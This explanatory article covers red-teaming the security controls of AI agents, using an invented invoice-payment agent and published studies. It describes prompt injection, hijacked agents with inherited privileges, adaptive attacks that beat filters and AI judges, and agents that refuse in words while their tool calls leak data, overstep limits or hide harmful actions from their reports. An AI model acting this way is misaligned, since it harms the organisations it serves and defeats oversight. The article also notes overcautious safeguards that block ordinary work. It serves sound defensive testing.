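# Red-team validation of AI agent security controls: what it tests and how it should be independently run

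## AI agents, their security controls and what a red team is

Red-team validation of an AI agent's security controls means having people or programs attack those controls, with permission, before anyone relies on them. The method comes from military planning and computer security and is now applied to a new kind of software. Organisations let AI models send mail, change records and move money, and they restrict and monitor those models with limits, filters, approvals and logs. A red team tries to make the agent do something its owner has prohibited, and reports how far it got.

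### What an agent is, and what acting changes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or changing records. Official definitions are similar. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an agent as a generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. Larger systems add software that coordinates several sub-agents. US federal documents from the autumn of 2026 use "SI agent" for the same thing, because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

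Take an invented company with an invoice agent. The agent reads the mail that suppliers send, matches each invoice to an order and drafts the payment. The company has put four controls around it:

- Restricted account access: the agent's credentials open the supplier mailbox, the order records and one payment account, and nothing else.
- A content filter, which checks incoming mail for text that looks like an instruction to the agent.
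- Human approval above a set sum, here €5,000. The payment system releases smaller drafts by itself.
- An activity log of every message the agent reads and every draft it writes.

The invoice agent makes payments itself, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer still needs someone to act on it. The company therefore has to protect everything the agent's credentials can reach, as well as the quality of the model's text. Anyone who can influence the agent has some control over how those credentials are used.

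Six national cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a very similar case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges manipulates into acting for them.

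The agencies present the scenario as a teaching example, not a real incident. In it, the organisation's log accurately recorded that the procurement agent had approved the payments, but this did not help anyone looking for an intruder. This matters for testing because an inspector who checked only whether logging was switched on would have found no problem.

### Prompt injection

People who defend agents worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it serve the attacker instead of its user. The attacker needs no account on the system. In the indirect form, the attacker only has to write something the agent will later process, such as any mail sent to the invoice agent from outside.

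In SQL injection, a similar-looking problem in older software, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely know how to prevent this, by using queries that keep the user's text in a separate slot so that the database engine can never treat it as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such repair is available for language models, because a model has no separate slot for data. It receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give its owner's instructions priority, mark outside material as data, or try to detect injections, but none of these builds a distinction between instructions and data into the underlying technology. David C bases this argument on how the models work, hedges it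 ("very possible", "a good chance"), and gives no rate at which attacks succeed. The argument implies that a company should treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after the defences are in place, and should put most of its effort into ordinary, non-AI limits on what the system can do.

David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools the stranger could use. The rule is attractive, but the invoice agent cannot follow it, because its whole job is to draft payments from the company's account based on suppliers' mail, and suppliers may not draft those payments themselves. Many useful agents are in the same position, so their owners need several controls and some evidence that those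 controls work together.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish directed actions, including those caused by prompt injection, from "uninstructed" ones, in which the agent itself oversteps its limits. They advise organisations to expect that highly capable agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A limit on the payment account applies to bad payments of both kinds, but a filter on incoming mail can't stop an agent that oversteps without outside prompting.

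### The kinds of control

A security control is a measure meant to prevent, limit, detect or stop harmful actions. Some controls are inside the agent, such as training a model to ignore instructions in documents, but most are outside it.

*Permissions and credentials* determine which accounts, data and tools the agent can use. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent should have no more access than its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that each agent should have its own identity, and that credentials for high-impact actions should be issued only at the moment of use.

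*Isolation* confines the agent to an environment from which a failure cannot easily spread. Typical measures are a sandbox, a list of permitted network addresses, and a barrier that keeps the agent from writing to its own logs.

*Input and output filters* inspect what goes into the model and what comes out. They catch some attacks, and the agencies describe input management as a partial mitigation. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase them.

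*Human approval* requires a person to confirm an action, usually one that is costly or hard to reverse, before the agent takes it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because if the agent decides, the control depends on the judgment it is supposed to check.

*Logging and monitoring* record what the agent did and raise an alarm when the pattern of actions looks wrong. This is difficult because agents' logs are long and repetitive, and an agent can act faster than anyone can watch.

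*Halt controls* let an operator or an automatic rule block or terminate the agent's activity. A related control, the fail-safe default, makes the agent stop and refer the matter to a person in an uncertain situation.

These controls fail in different ways. If an agent's credential does not grant access to the payroll system, manipulating the model will not change that, provided the engineers configured the credential correctly. A filter or trained-in caution only makes a successful attack less likely. Approval depends on the approver's attention, which can lapse, and a log does not prevent anything by itself.

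For that reason, the control set is the natural thing to test, meaning all the controls that an organisation relies on together for one agent in one deployment. Suppose a fraudulent request gets past the invoice agent's content filter. If the request is for €40,000, someone in the finance department still has to approve it. If it is for €900, nobody sees the draft, and only the account limits can stop the payment. The same four controls give quite different protection in the two cases, which testing the filter alone would not reveal.

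### NIST's control overlays

The closest thing to an official control set for AI is a series of "control overlays" from NIST, and the part about agents is unfinished. NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, lists hundreds of security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, adapts their wording and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST plans to cover five use cases, two of which concern agents. One is for single agents, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the other as several agents working together with limited human supervision.

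The timetable has slipped. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last in a series of five reports and aimed to finalise them all in 2027, resources permitting. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the responsible group, expected a draft for agents in late summer or early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 20 October, the renamed project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, but no draft for agents.

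There is therefore only a sketch so far, for predictive AI such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applications. It still gives a good idea of the form. Each entry names a control and lists the stages of the system's life it applies to, the assumptions behind it, the adaptations for AI and the attacks it addresses. For example, the entry for least privilege extends the principle from people to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests giving each service its own identity. The table compares the six kinds of control with the closest entries NIST has proposed and with what the invoice agent has.

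| Kind of control | Closest entries in NIST's January 2026 outline | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and credentials | AC-06 Least Privilege; AC-03 Access Enforcement | Restricted account access |
| Isolation | SC-39 Process Isolation; SC-32 System Partitioning | Not among its four controls |
| Input and output filters | SI-10 Information Input Validation; SI-15 Information Output Filtering | Content filter on supplier mail |
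| Human approval | No entry for approving single actions | Approval above €5,000 |
| Logging and monitoring | AU-02 Event Logging; SI-04 System Monitoring | Activity log |
| Means to halt | SI-17 Fail-Safe Procedures | Not among its four controls |

(In these control numbers "SI" stands for System and Information Integrity, a family of controls much older than the government's new term for AI.)

The fourth row probably has a gap because a model that only predicts takes few actions for anyone to approve. An overlay for agents would presumably have to fill it. NIST also assumes that the organisation already runs NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard package of controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm. An agent's controls therefore include many that are not specific to AI. For example, the password policy on the payment server also protects the invoice agent's account, and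 an attacker can exploit a weak policy whichever team owns it.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its new taxonomy of attacks on AI systems for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents and includes a separate index of attacks on them. Testers can therefore already use NIST's draft terms for attacks on agents, although its list of controls against those attacks is still to come.

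### Red teams

A red team is a group authorised to act as an adversary against a system and report what it achieved. The name dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, used a red and a blue team to argue over which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. Early red teams mostly tried to think like an opponent, but in the Eligible Receiver exercise of June 1997 the team also carried out attacks. National Security Agency staff playing hostile hackers used publicly available tools to break into Defense Department networks whose defenders had received no warning. Companies later adopted the practice for their own networks.

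AI developers at first used "red teaming", a term borrowed from network security, for something narrower. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe it, largely for dangerous or offensive answers. Red-teaming an agent is closer to the term's meaning in network security, because the target is again a system with accounts and permissions. NIST, NSA and CISA now advise organisations to test and red-team their control measures before deploying them, using both people and AI systems. They advise using AI systems only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm anything critical.

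People often use "red teaming" to describe four other kinds of check. The most similar is a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into an agreed system, usually with the defenders' knowledge, and list the weaknesses they find. A red team starts from an adversary's goal, may combine technical attacks with deceiving staff, and often works without warning the defenders so that it also tests their response. The distinction is blurred in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name the two separately when they recommend regular assessments of running agents, while SP 800-53 lists red-team exercises as an enhancement of penetration testing. The January outline includes penetration testing but not that enhancement.

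A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks or attacks with a scoring rule. It allows comparison between systems, but its attacks do not adapt to the defence. The six agencies caution that existing evaluation methods for agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. An automated scan uses a program to look for known weaknesses and misconfigurations. It is easy to repeat, and NIST proposes running one at deployment and again after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline. An audit compares records and settings with a standard or policy. It may include examining the results of attacks, but not carrying them out.

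At the invented company, a scan might find that the agent's mail software is out of date. A benchmark would score the underlying model on a set of known injections, none of them written with this company's payment rules in mind. Auditors would sample payments above €5,000 and check that somebody signed each one. Penetration testers would look for a way into the payment server. A red team would get a goal, such as causing a payment to an account that belongs to no supplier, and a list of what it may not touch. It could target the mailbox, the finance staff, the server or a combination, and it would report whether the money would have left, which control, if any, stopped it, and whether anybody noticed.

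## The claim being tested and what counts as failing it

A red team needs a goal, such as causing a payment to an account that belongs to no supplier. The agent's owner has to state that such a payment will not happen, precisely enough for both sides to agree on whether an attack has disproved the claim.

### From "secure" to a control claim

"The invoice agent is secure" is too vague to test. A tester can show that a system is insecure by breaking into it, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack nobody has tried may still work. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, a paper from Microsoft Research, Herley (2016) explains that a promise that nothing bad will happen covers an open-ended future, so no period without incidents is long enough to confirm it. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble.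 Those years did not prove that the password was safe, or that the people who call such passwords unsafe were wrong.

People usually make a security claim testable by defining security as meeting a list of stated goals, which an observer can check. But the goals depend on assumptions about the attacker, and a system can meet all the goals while its owner still loses money to an attack nobody listed. Herley points out that a successful attack will eventually show an owner who underestimated attackers the mistake, but nothing will ever reveal an overestimate, so the company goes on paying for defences it does not need.

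A control claim is a testable statement that a set of controls stops a named attacker from causing a named outcome under stated conditions. It has five parts: the asset, the forbidden outcome, the attacker, the conditions and the threshold at which the owner accepts or rejects the result. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues use nearly the same parts in *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark that runs automated red-teaming tools against ten open-source agent applications. One of these, a banking assistant that helps a user pay invoices, closely resembles the invented company's agent.

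| Part | Banking assistant of Zhou and colleagues | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The user's bank account | The company's payment account |
| Forbidden outcome | A payment to the attacker instead of the legitimate vendor | A payment to a bank account outside the supplier register |
| Attacker | A third party who writes the note on one invoice and sees only an acknowledgment | An outsider who can send mail to the supplier mailbox and has no account inside the company |
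| Conditions | One registered invoice, one fixed request from the user, no follow-up | The current model, settings and four controls, with the finance team working as usual |
| Threshold | None, because the benchmark compares attack tools | Never above €5,000; below that, at most one in 1,000 attempts |

The company claims that an outsider who can only send mail to the supplier mailbox cannot cause a payment above €5,000 to a bank account outside the supplier register, and can cause a smaller one in at most one of 1,000 attempts. The claim applies while the agent runs with its current model, settings and controls and the finance team works as usual. The figures are invented, and in a real company whoever would answer for the loss should choose them, because a red team cannot know how much fraud the business can absorb.

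### What the agent writes and what it does

The forbidden outcome is a payment, so the testers have to monitor payments. Many safety tests check only the model's text.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time mock tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked the models to use them in ways they should not. They scored the final message and the tool calls separately over 17,420 runs. In some runs, the model refused in words, citing data protection, but had called the tools that fetched and exported the data. Even when a system prompt told the models to check their authorisation before every call, 219 such runs occurred across the six models.

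*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' responses to matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The models were open-weight and fairly small by current standards, and they ran without memory or planning software, so these percentages probably won't carry over to a commercial agent. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes open-weight models that issued a search call before declining in words, so someone who read only the last line of the transcript would see a proper refusal.

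The invoice company's agent might likewise tell a stranger that it cannot share other suppliers' details after it has already sent those details with its mail tool.

Some red-teaming software checks what an agent writes but not what it does. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, sends prompts to a model and scores the replies, but it does not by itself observe tool calls, according to *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. If an agent writes that it will disable the firewall, PyRIT records the sentence whether or not the firewall goes down. A test based on text can therefore report harm that never happened or miss harm that did. The Cloud Security Alliance advises teams to record the actual tool calls and compare them with what the agent wrote.

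An early refusal may not last, so a tester who stops at the first answer can record a pass for an agent that would later fail. In one run by Zhou and colleagues, an office assistant refused an ordinary member's request for a confidential memo in the first exchange, but by the fifth it had posted the protected details to the group.

### Establishing that an attack succeeded

The most reliable evidence comes from the systems the agent acts on. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, each scenario has an "oracle", a program that reads the application's records through access the attacker does not have. For the banking assistant, the oracle saves a list of the transactions on the user's account just before the user asks for help with a bill, then checks for a new outgoing payment to the attacker. It saves the list at that point because records the attacker created while setting up the test could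 otherwise be counted as the agent's actions.

In one run the assistant read the invoice, selected the attacker as payee, chose a payment method and asked the user to confirm. The test included no further message from the user, so the run ended there. It did not count as a successful attack, which is correct by the stated criterion because no money moved. But the confirmation step stopped the payment only because nobody answered, and a hurried user might have agreed. At the invoice company, where small payments need no confirmation, the same behaviour on a small invoice would have cost money. An owner therefore needs the record of the steps as well as the verdict.

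System records also have limits. The log entry for a fraudulent payment can look normal, as with the six agencies' procurement agent, and the error appears only when someone compares the account number with a supplier register that the agent cannot edit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which reviews agents across many settings, recommends database fields and transaction receipts as evidence independent of the model's own report. It also warns that the checking mechanism can itself be attacked, for instance when an agent alters the object being checked.

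The agent's own account is the weakest evidence. The *World-Acting Systems* review argues that if the acting model is the only judge, its errors as a judge will correlate with its errors as an actor, and it has an incentive to rationalise what it did. A separate AI judge is better, and some questions are hard to settle without one. A program can search outgoing mail for an exact account number, but it can't easily tell whether a paraphrase reveals a client's plans. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, therefore uses both code and AI judges. Code checks plain facts, such as whether the agent sent one reply in the right email thread. An AI judge compares the agent's database changes with those of a reference solution and looks for unrelated damage, and another check covers only the agent's report to the user. People then reviewed a sample of the AI judges' verdicts against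 the evidence.

That human sample is worth the effort because two AI judges can agree and both be wrong. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to decide whether a text was a refusal and validated it against Claude Fable 5, with 97.4% agreement on 538 examples. Both models come from Anthropic, so the figure is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Cartagena and Teixeira mention an older agent test, ToolEmu, whose AI judge's agreement with human annotators scored 0.478 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fixed rules also make mistakes, and the ones Gupta and colleagues wrote to detect unsafe tool calls also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

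### Existence, design and performance

Someone who asks whether a company "has" human approval may be asking whether the control exists, whether its design is sound, or whether it works under attack. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

At the invoice company, an auditor can check the payment system's settings to confirm that payments above €5,000 require approval. To judge the design, a reviewer would ask whether the approver sees the recipient's account number next to the one in the supplier register, or only a name and a sum, and whether the limit applies to each draft or to a day's total. Testing the control's performance requires an attack. For example, testers could send a false invoice for €40,000 among sixty genuine ones on the last day of the month and see whether somebody in finance notices it or approves it.

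A list of controls can look good even when the controls do little. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a US law firm's account of its tests on several agents, reports that many guardrails were instructions in a prompt, which the agent could reinterpret or overwrite, with nothing outside the model to enforce them. The firm also found that human approval was more often a feature of the interface than a useful security boundary. ZwillGen gives no counts and has a commercial interest in such tests, so its account is evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often. According to METR, a nonprofit evaluator whose staff took part, outside testers in 2026 found vulnerabilities in the internal agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI.

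Even a test under attack can give the wrong answer about a control if it measures the wrong thing. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their requests with no enforcement, with silent logging, and with software rules that blocked forbidden tool calls. The blocking rules reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. The rules were meant to stop those calls from taking effect, so leaks are the right measure of whether they worked. Someone who counted only attempts would wrongly conclude that the rules did nothing.

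### One control fails, or the whole set fails

Suppose a false €40,000 invoice gets past both the content filter and the agent, but a finance employee rejects it. The filter and the agent have failed, but the company's claim about its controls still holds. The red team should report both failures anyway, because protection against that attack now depends on one person's attention.

The set of controls can also fail when each control works as intended. Suppose a false invoice for €900 contains no hidden instructions, and the agent wrongly matches it to an open order. The filter detects nothing, the payment needs no approval, and the log records it correctly. The agent pays the false invoice, even though each of the four controls might have passed its own test.

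The usual argument for layering controls is that their miss rates multiply, which assumes that the controls fail independently. If three controls each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. If the same attacks defeat all three, the extra controls add nothing and one attack in ten gets through. Testing each control separately would give the same results in both cases, even though the share of attacks that get through differs by a factor of 100.

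For two controls facing the same attacks there is an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that each control misses, and ρ the correlation between their failures. Then:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When two controls each miss 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% if their misses are uncorrelated, 4.6% if the correlation is 0.4, and 10% if it is 1. With a moderate correlation of 0.4, the pair lets through nearly five times as many attacks as multiplying the two miss rates would predict.

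Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for controls that check an agent's proposed actions before they run. The test used 560 actions that the controls should have blocked. A layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and an AI judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%, or seven actions. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% should both have missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.43. Language models apparently tend to miss the same actions as each other, while text-matching rules miss different ones. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap comes from the judges' similarity and how much from some actions being hard to classify. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32%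 to 62%, depending on the method.

The same data are evidence against buying controls based on their individual scores. Adding a pack of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations to a person as misses. But the added rules caught no action that the existing rules and any three of the judges had all let through. All these figures come from a fixed test, in which nobody adapted the actions to the defences. On one outside collection of actions, the rule layer missed 52.9% even though no attacker was trying to evade it. An attacker who adapts would search for the actions that every layer misses.

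Multiplication also assumes that every control gets a chance to act. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with assumed rates. A filter on the user's input barely affects instructions in a retrieved document, so adding it reduces the share of attacks that get through only from 80% to 76%. They also list several reasons why controls fail together, such as that they are built from the same family of models or can't read the same language. For the invoice agent, the company should count only the controls that a given attack would meet, which excludes approval when the sum is small.

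Testing each control separately and combining the results can give the wrong failure rate for the assembled set. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around older open-weight chat models, and estimates built from one-at-a-time tests fell below the assembled set's real failure rate in every comparison precise enough to tell. The error could also run the other way. They explain that an attacker adjusts each attack to the control being tested, so the message that beats the filter and the one that deceives the approver may be different, and perhaps neither would beat both. The assembled set could then be stronger than the separate results suggest. Assembly can also break a control outright. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' memory, researchers wrapped four defences around one another, and one component lost access to the stored data and failed on every question.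 They noticed because it crashed, and they point out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

### Whether one success refutes the claim

Red teams are often judged on whether they "got in", on the reasoning that a successful attack proves the owner's promise of protection false. That reasoning is sound when the owner has claimed that something cannot happen. A single payment of €5,001 to an unregistered account refutes the first half of the company's claim, however many earlier attempts failed.

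An attack disproves the claim only if it falls within the claim's terms. If the testers used a finance employee's password, they have not disproved a claim about outsiders who can only send mail. The result should still concern the owner because, in Herley's terms, the attacker has stepped outside the model and shown that the stated goals were not sufficient. The red team should report it as a separate finding, and the company probably needs a broader claim.

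A single success is less conclusive for the second half of the company's claim, which is about a rate. If the true rate is exactly the permitted one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in 50 attempts and 63% in 1,000. One success in 1,000 attempts is therefore roughly consistent with the claim, while one in 50 is a reason to doubt it and run more attempts. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true when a person repeats whatever worked last time. An attack success rate is therefore specific to the test set-up that produced it.

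Claims about detection need different evidence again. If the company claims that finance will learn of any payment to an unregistered account within an hour, that claim can be true even when the money leaves. It can also fail without any loss, for example if the bank rejects the payment and nobody at the company notices the attempt. To test a claim that damage is limited, such as that no attack can cost more than €10,000 a day, the testers have to continue after their first success and add up what they could have taken.

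### Reproduction, severity and rules fixed in advance

Agents do not behave identically from one run to the next. Zhou and colleagues ran four red-teaming tools three times each on 46 scenarios, restoring the application to a saved state before every attempt, for 552 valid runs. Verified success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4% per tool. At least one tool succeeded in 18 scenarios. Every tool succeeded at least once in twelve of those, but every run succeeded in only seven. In four scenarios, only one of the twelve runs succeeded. A team that tried each scenario once could easily have missed the rarer failures. The agents used small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones.

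A single successful attack refutes a claim that the outcome was impossible, provided system records establish that it happened. This holds even if nobody can repeat the attack, since in a live account the money would already be gone. Repeating it helps to estimate how often it succeeds and to find the cause. For that purpose, ZwillGen recommends keeping the prompts, tool calls, timestamps, logs and configuration changes behind each finding. The exact model version should be kept too, because a company that tries to reproduce last week's attack may be attacking a different model without knowing it. Yang requested one model and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches, usually with no sign of it except in a field recorded with each call.

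The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how serious they were. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, three tools each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs, but some of those successes were partial disclosures, and the tools earned full credit in only 29, 27 and 25 runs. In one scenario with four secret credentials, each successful attack exposed just one.

Failed attacks also vary in how close they come to succeeding. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measure this as trajectory progress. Testers first write down a sequence of K tool calls that would complete the attacker's objective. They then count M, the number of calls from the start of that sequence that the agent makes in order, and report M/K. An agent that makes the first three of four calls scores 0.75. The score separates an attack that the agent ignored from one that nearly worked.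 Zhu and Yang define success separately, as completion of the objective. An agent that did the same damage by another route could get a low progress score.

All of this could be disputed afterwards, so the company and the red team should agree on the scoring before the first attack. In Yang's study, some of the controls could return "review", which refers the action to a person. One AI judge did so for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Changing whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions, and counting it as a catch favoured the judge that referred more cases. The right choice depends on whether someone will handle the referral. At the invoice company, a query about €40,000 goes to finance, while one about €900 might go to an unmonitored mailbox.

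The written rules should also cover partial leaks, drafts awaiting approval and runs that break down. Zhou and colleagues excluded ten invalid or incomplete attempts from their results because an attack that never reached the agent is no evidence that the agent resisted it. Written rules prevent the owner from narrowing the claim after it fails and the red team from redefining success after finding nothing.

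### Passing by blocking useful work

An invoice agent that never pays anybody would pass every test described so far. Testers therefore also need to measure how well the agent does its ordinary work. Zhu and Yang use benign task utility, the share of normal tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. They warn that a weak agent may look safe because it lacks the ability to carry out the attacker's task.

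Of the five models Gupta and colleagues tested, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe tool calls under normal prompting, at 11% of harmful requests. But it called a tool on only 11% of those requests, so every call it made on them was unsafe. On harmless requests it used a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. A buyer who ranked the models by unsafe calls alone would have put Command R first.

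False alarms add up across a control set because a genuine invoice, like an attack, has to get past every control. If three controls each wrongly stop 2% of genuine invoices, and do so independently, together they stop 5.9%. Measured results can be far worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the results of separate tests and estimated a false-refusal rate of 60% for their seven safeguards. When assembled, the set refused 83% of harmless requests, so a business would probably not keep it switched on.

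*The Price of Safety* measures a defence's drawbacks by changing only the defence and keeping the model, memory system, questions and judge the same. The invoice company could do something similar by running last month's genuine invoices through a test copy of the agent, with each control switched off in turn and then with all of them on. It could then add a condition to its claim, such as that the agent still processes 98% of genuine invoices without extra manual work. A set of controls that stopped every attack but held up one genuine invoice in ten would then fail the test.

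## How strong the simulated attacker must be

The invoice company's claim covers an outsider who can only send mail to the supplier mailbox. That description fits someone who sends one clumsy message, but it also fits a fraud gang that sends 2,000 messages over three months and improves each one. If a red team imitates the clumsy sender and finds nothing, the company has learned very little about how its controls would hold up against the gang. The company therefore has to describe the attacker more fully in its claim.

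### Knowledge, access, skill, time and attempts

An attacker model describes what an attacker knows and can reach, how skilled they are, how long they have and how often they can try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives most of these details for a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. The security firm Gray Swan hosted the competition, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The table compares the competition's attacker model with a fuller version of the invented one for the invoice company.

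| | Competition attacker | Invoice company's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The conversation so far, the exact action to cause, the tools already used | The €5,000 limit and the look of a genuine invoice, but not the agent's instructions |
| Access | One passage in one outside source, such as an email or web page | Any mail to the supplier mailbox |
| Skill | Anyone who signed up, from beginners to experts | Professionals who have attacked agents before |
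| Time | Three weeks | Four weeks |
| Attempts | About 272,000 in all, 12,000 of them against Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,000 messages |

Giving testers inside knowledge makes a failed attack more informative and a successful one less so. If testers who have read the agent's instructions can't obtain a payment, a stranger who has to guess them probably can't either. If they do obtain one, the company still has to find out whether a stranger could have. It should be slow to assume that a stranger couldn't, because such secrets leak. For example, a supplier could work out the approval limit by noticing which invoices the company pays on the same day.

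The attacker's access determines which controls the attack has to get past. An attacker who can only send email has to get past the filter and the agent, while one with a finance employee's password can skip both. Dziemian and colleagues also limited the agent to one turn and gave the attacker no chance to reply, so they did not measure attacks that build up over several exchanges.

Skill is the hardest of the five to specify, and it can matter more than the number of testers. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of those groups each came from a single participant. Without those four people, the competition might not have produced some of its most widely applicable attacks. "Ten testers for two weeks" is therefore a weak description of a red team unless the report also describes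 the testers' previous work.

An attacker with more money can spend more time learning. The competition's prize pool was $40,000, or about $86 per participant. Somebody who expects to steal €100,000 from a company can afford to spend longer on the attack than a participant could for that amount.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Testers write the attacks for a fixed test in advance, while the attacker in an adaptive test sees what fails and changes approach. An agent that looks safe in a fixed test can look weak in an adaptive one.

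The standard illustration is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich in which agents work in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies and encounter hidden instructions. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

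The red teamers developed their attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% does not come from tailoring attacks to the tasks used to measure them. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings. The model was the same in both measurements, so the whole difference came from the attacker. A buyer who saw only the first figure might have wrongly inferred from the new model's better resistance to old attacks that it was hard to hijack.

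Newer models show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three of Anthropic's 2026 models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that relied on a fixed disguise, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted over several rounds. The study tested for harmful answers rather than harmful actions, so it supports the general point about adaptation but gives no attack success rate for agents.

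Another weakness of fixed tests is that their results depend on which models the attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition on every model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks collected from Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. A test set built from attacks on weak models will therefore give a strong model an almost perfect score even if a determined attacker could beat it.

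A fixed test is still worth running because real attackers also try old attacks, which take little effort, and because a company can repeat the test after every change to check whether a control that used to work has stopped working. But a good score is evidence only about attackers who do not adapt, so it does not show that the controls would stop the fraud gang, which does.

### What the public competitions found

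The largest public test of agents so far, by number of attempts, took place in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios, for prizes totalling $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its own rules, and every model failed at least once on every target behaviour. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all behaviours when given ten.

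Gray Swan's later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, set a harder goal. In most scenarios, participants had to cause the harmful action and keep the agent's final message from revealing it. They succeeded 8,648 times, and the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because human attackers keep searching after a model has learned to resist the known attacks.

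Participants found at least one way to make Opus 4.5 do serious harm in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, even though their success rate was only 0.5%. For every model, successes rose roughly in a straight line with attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of attacks when the competition closed.

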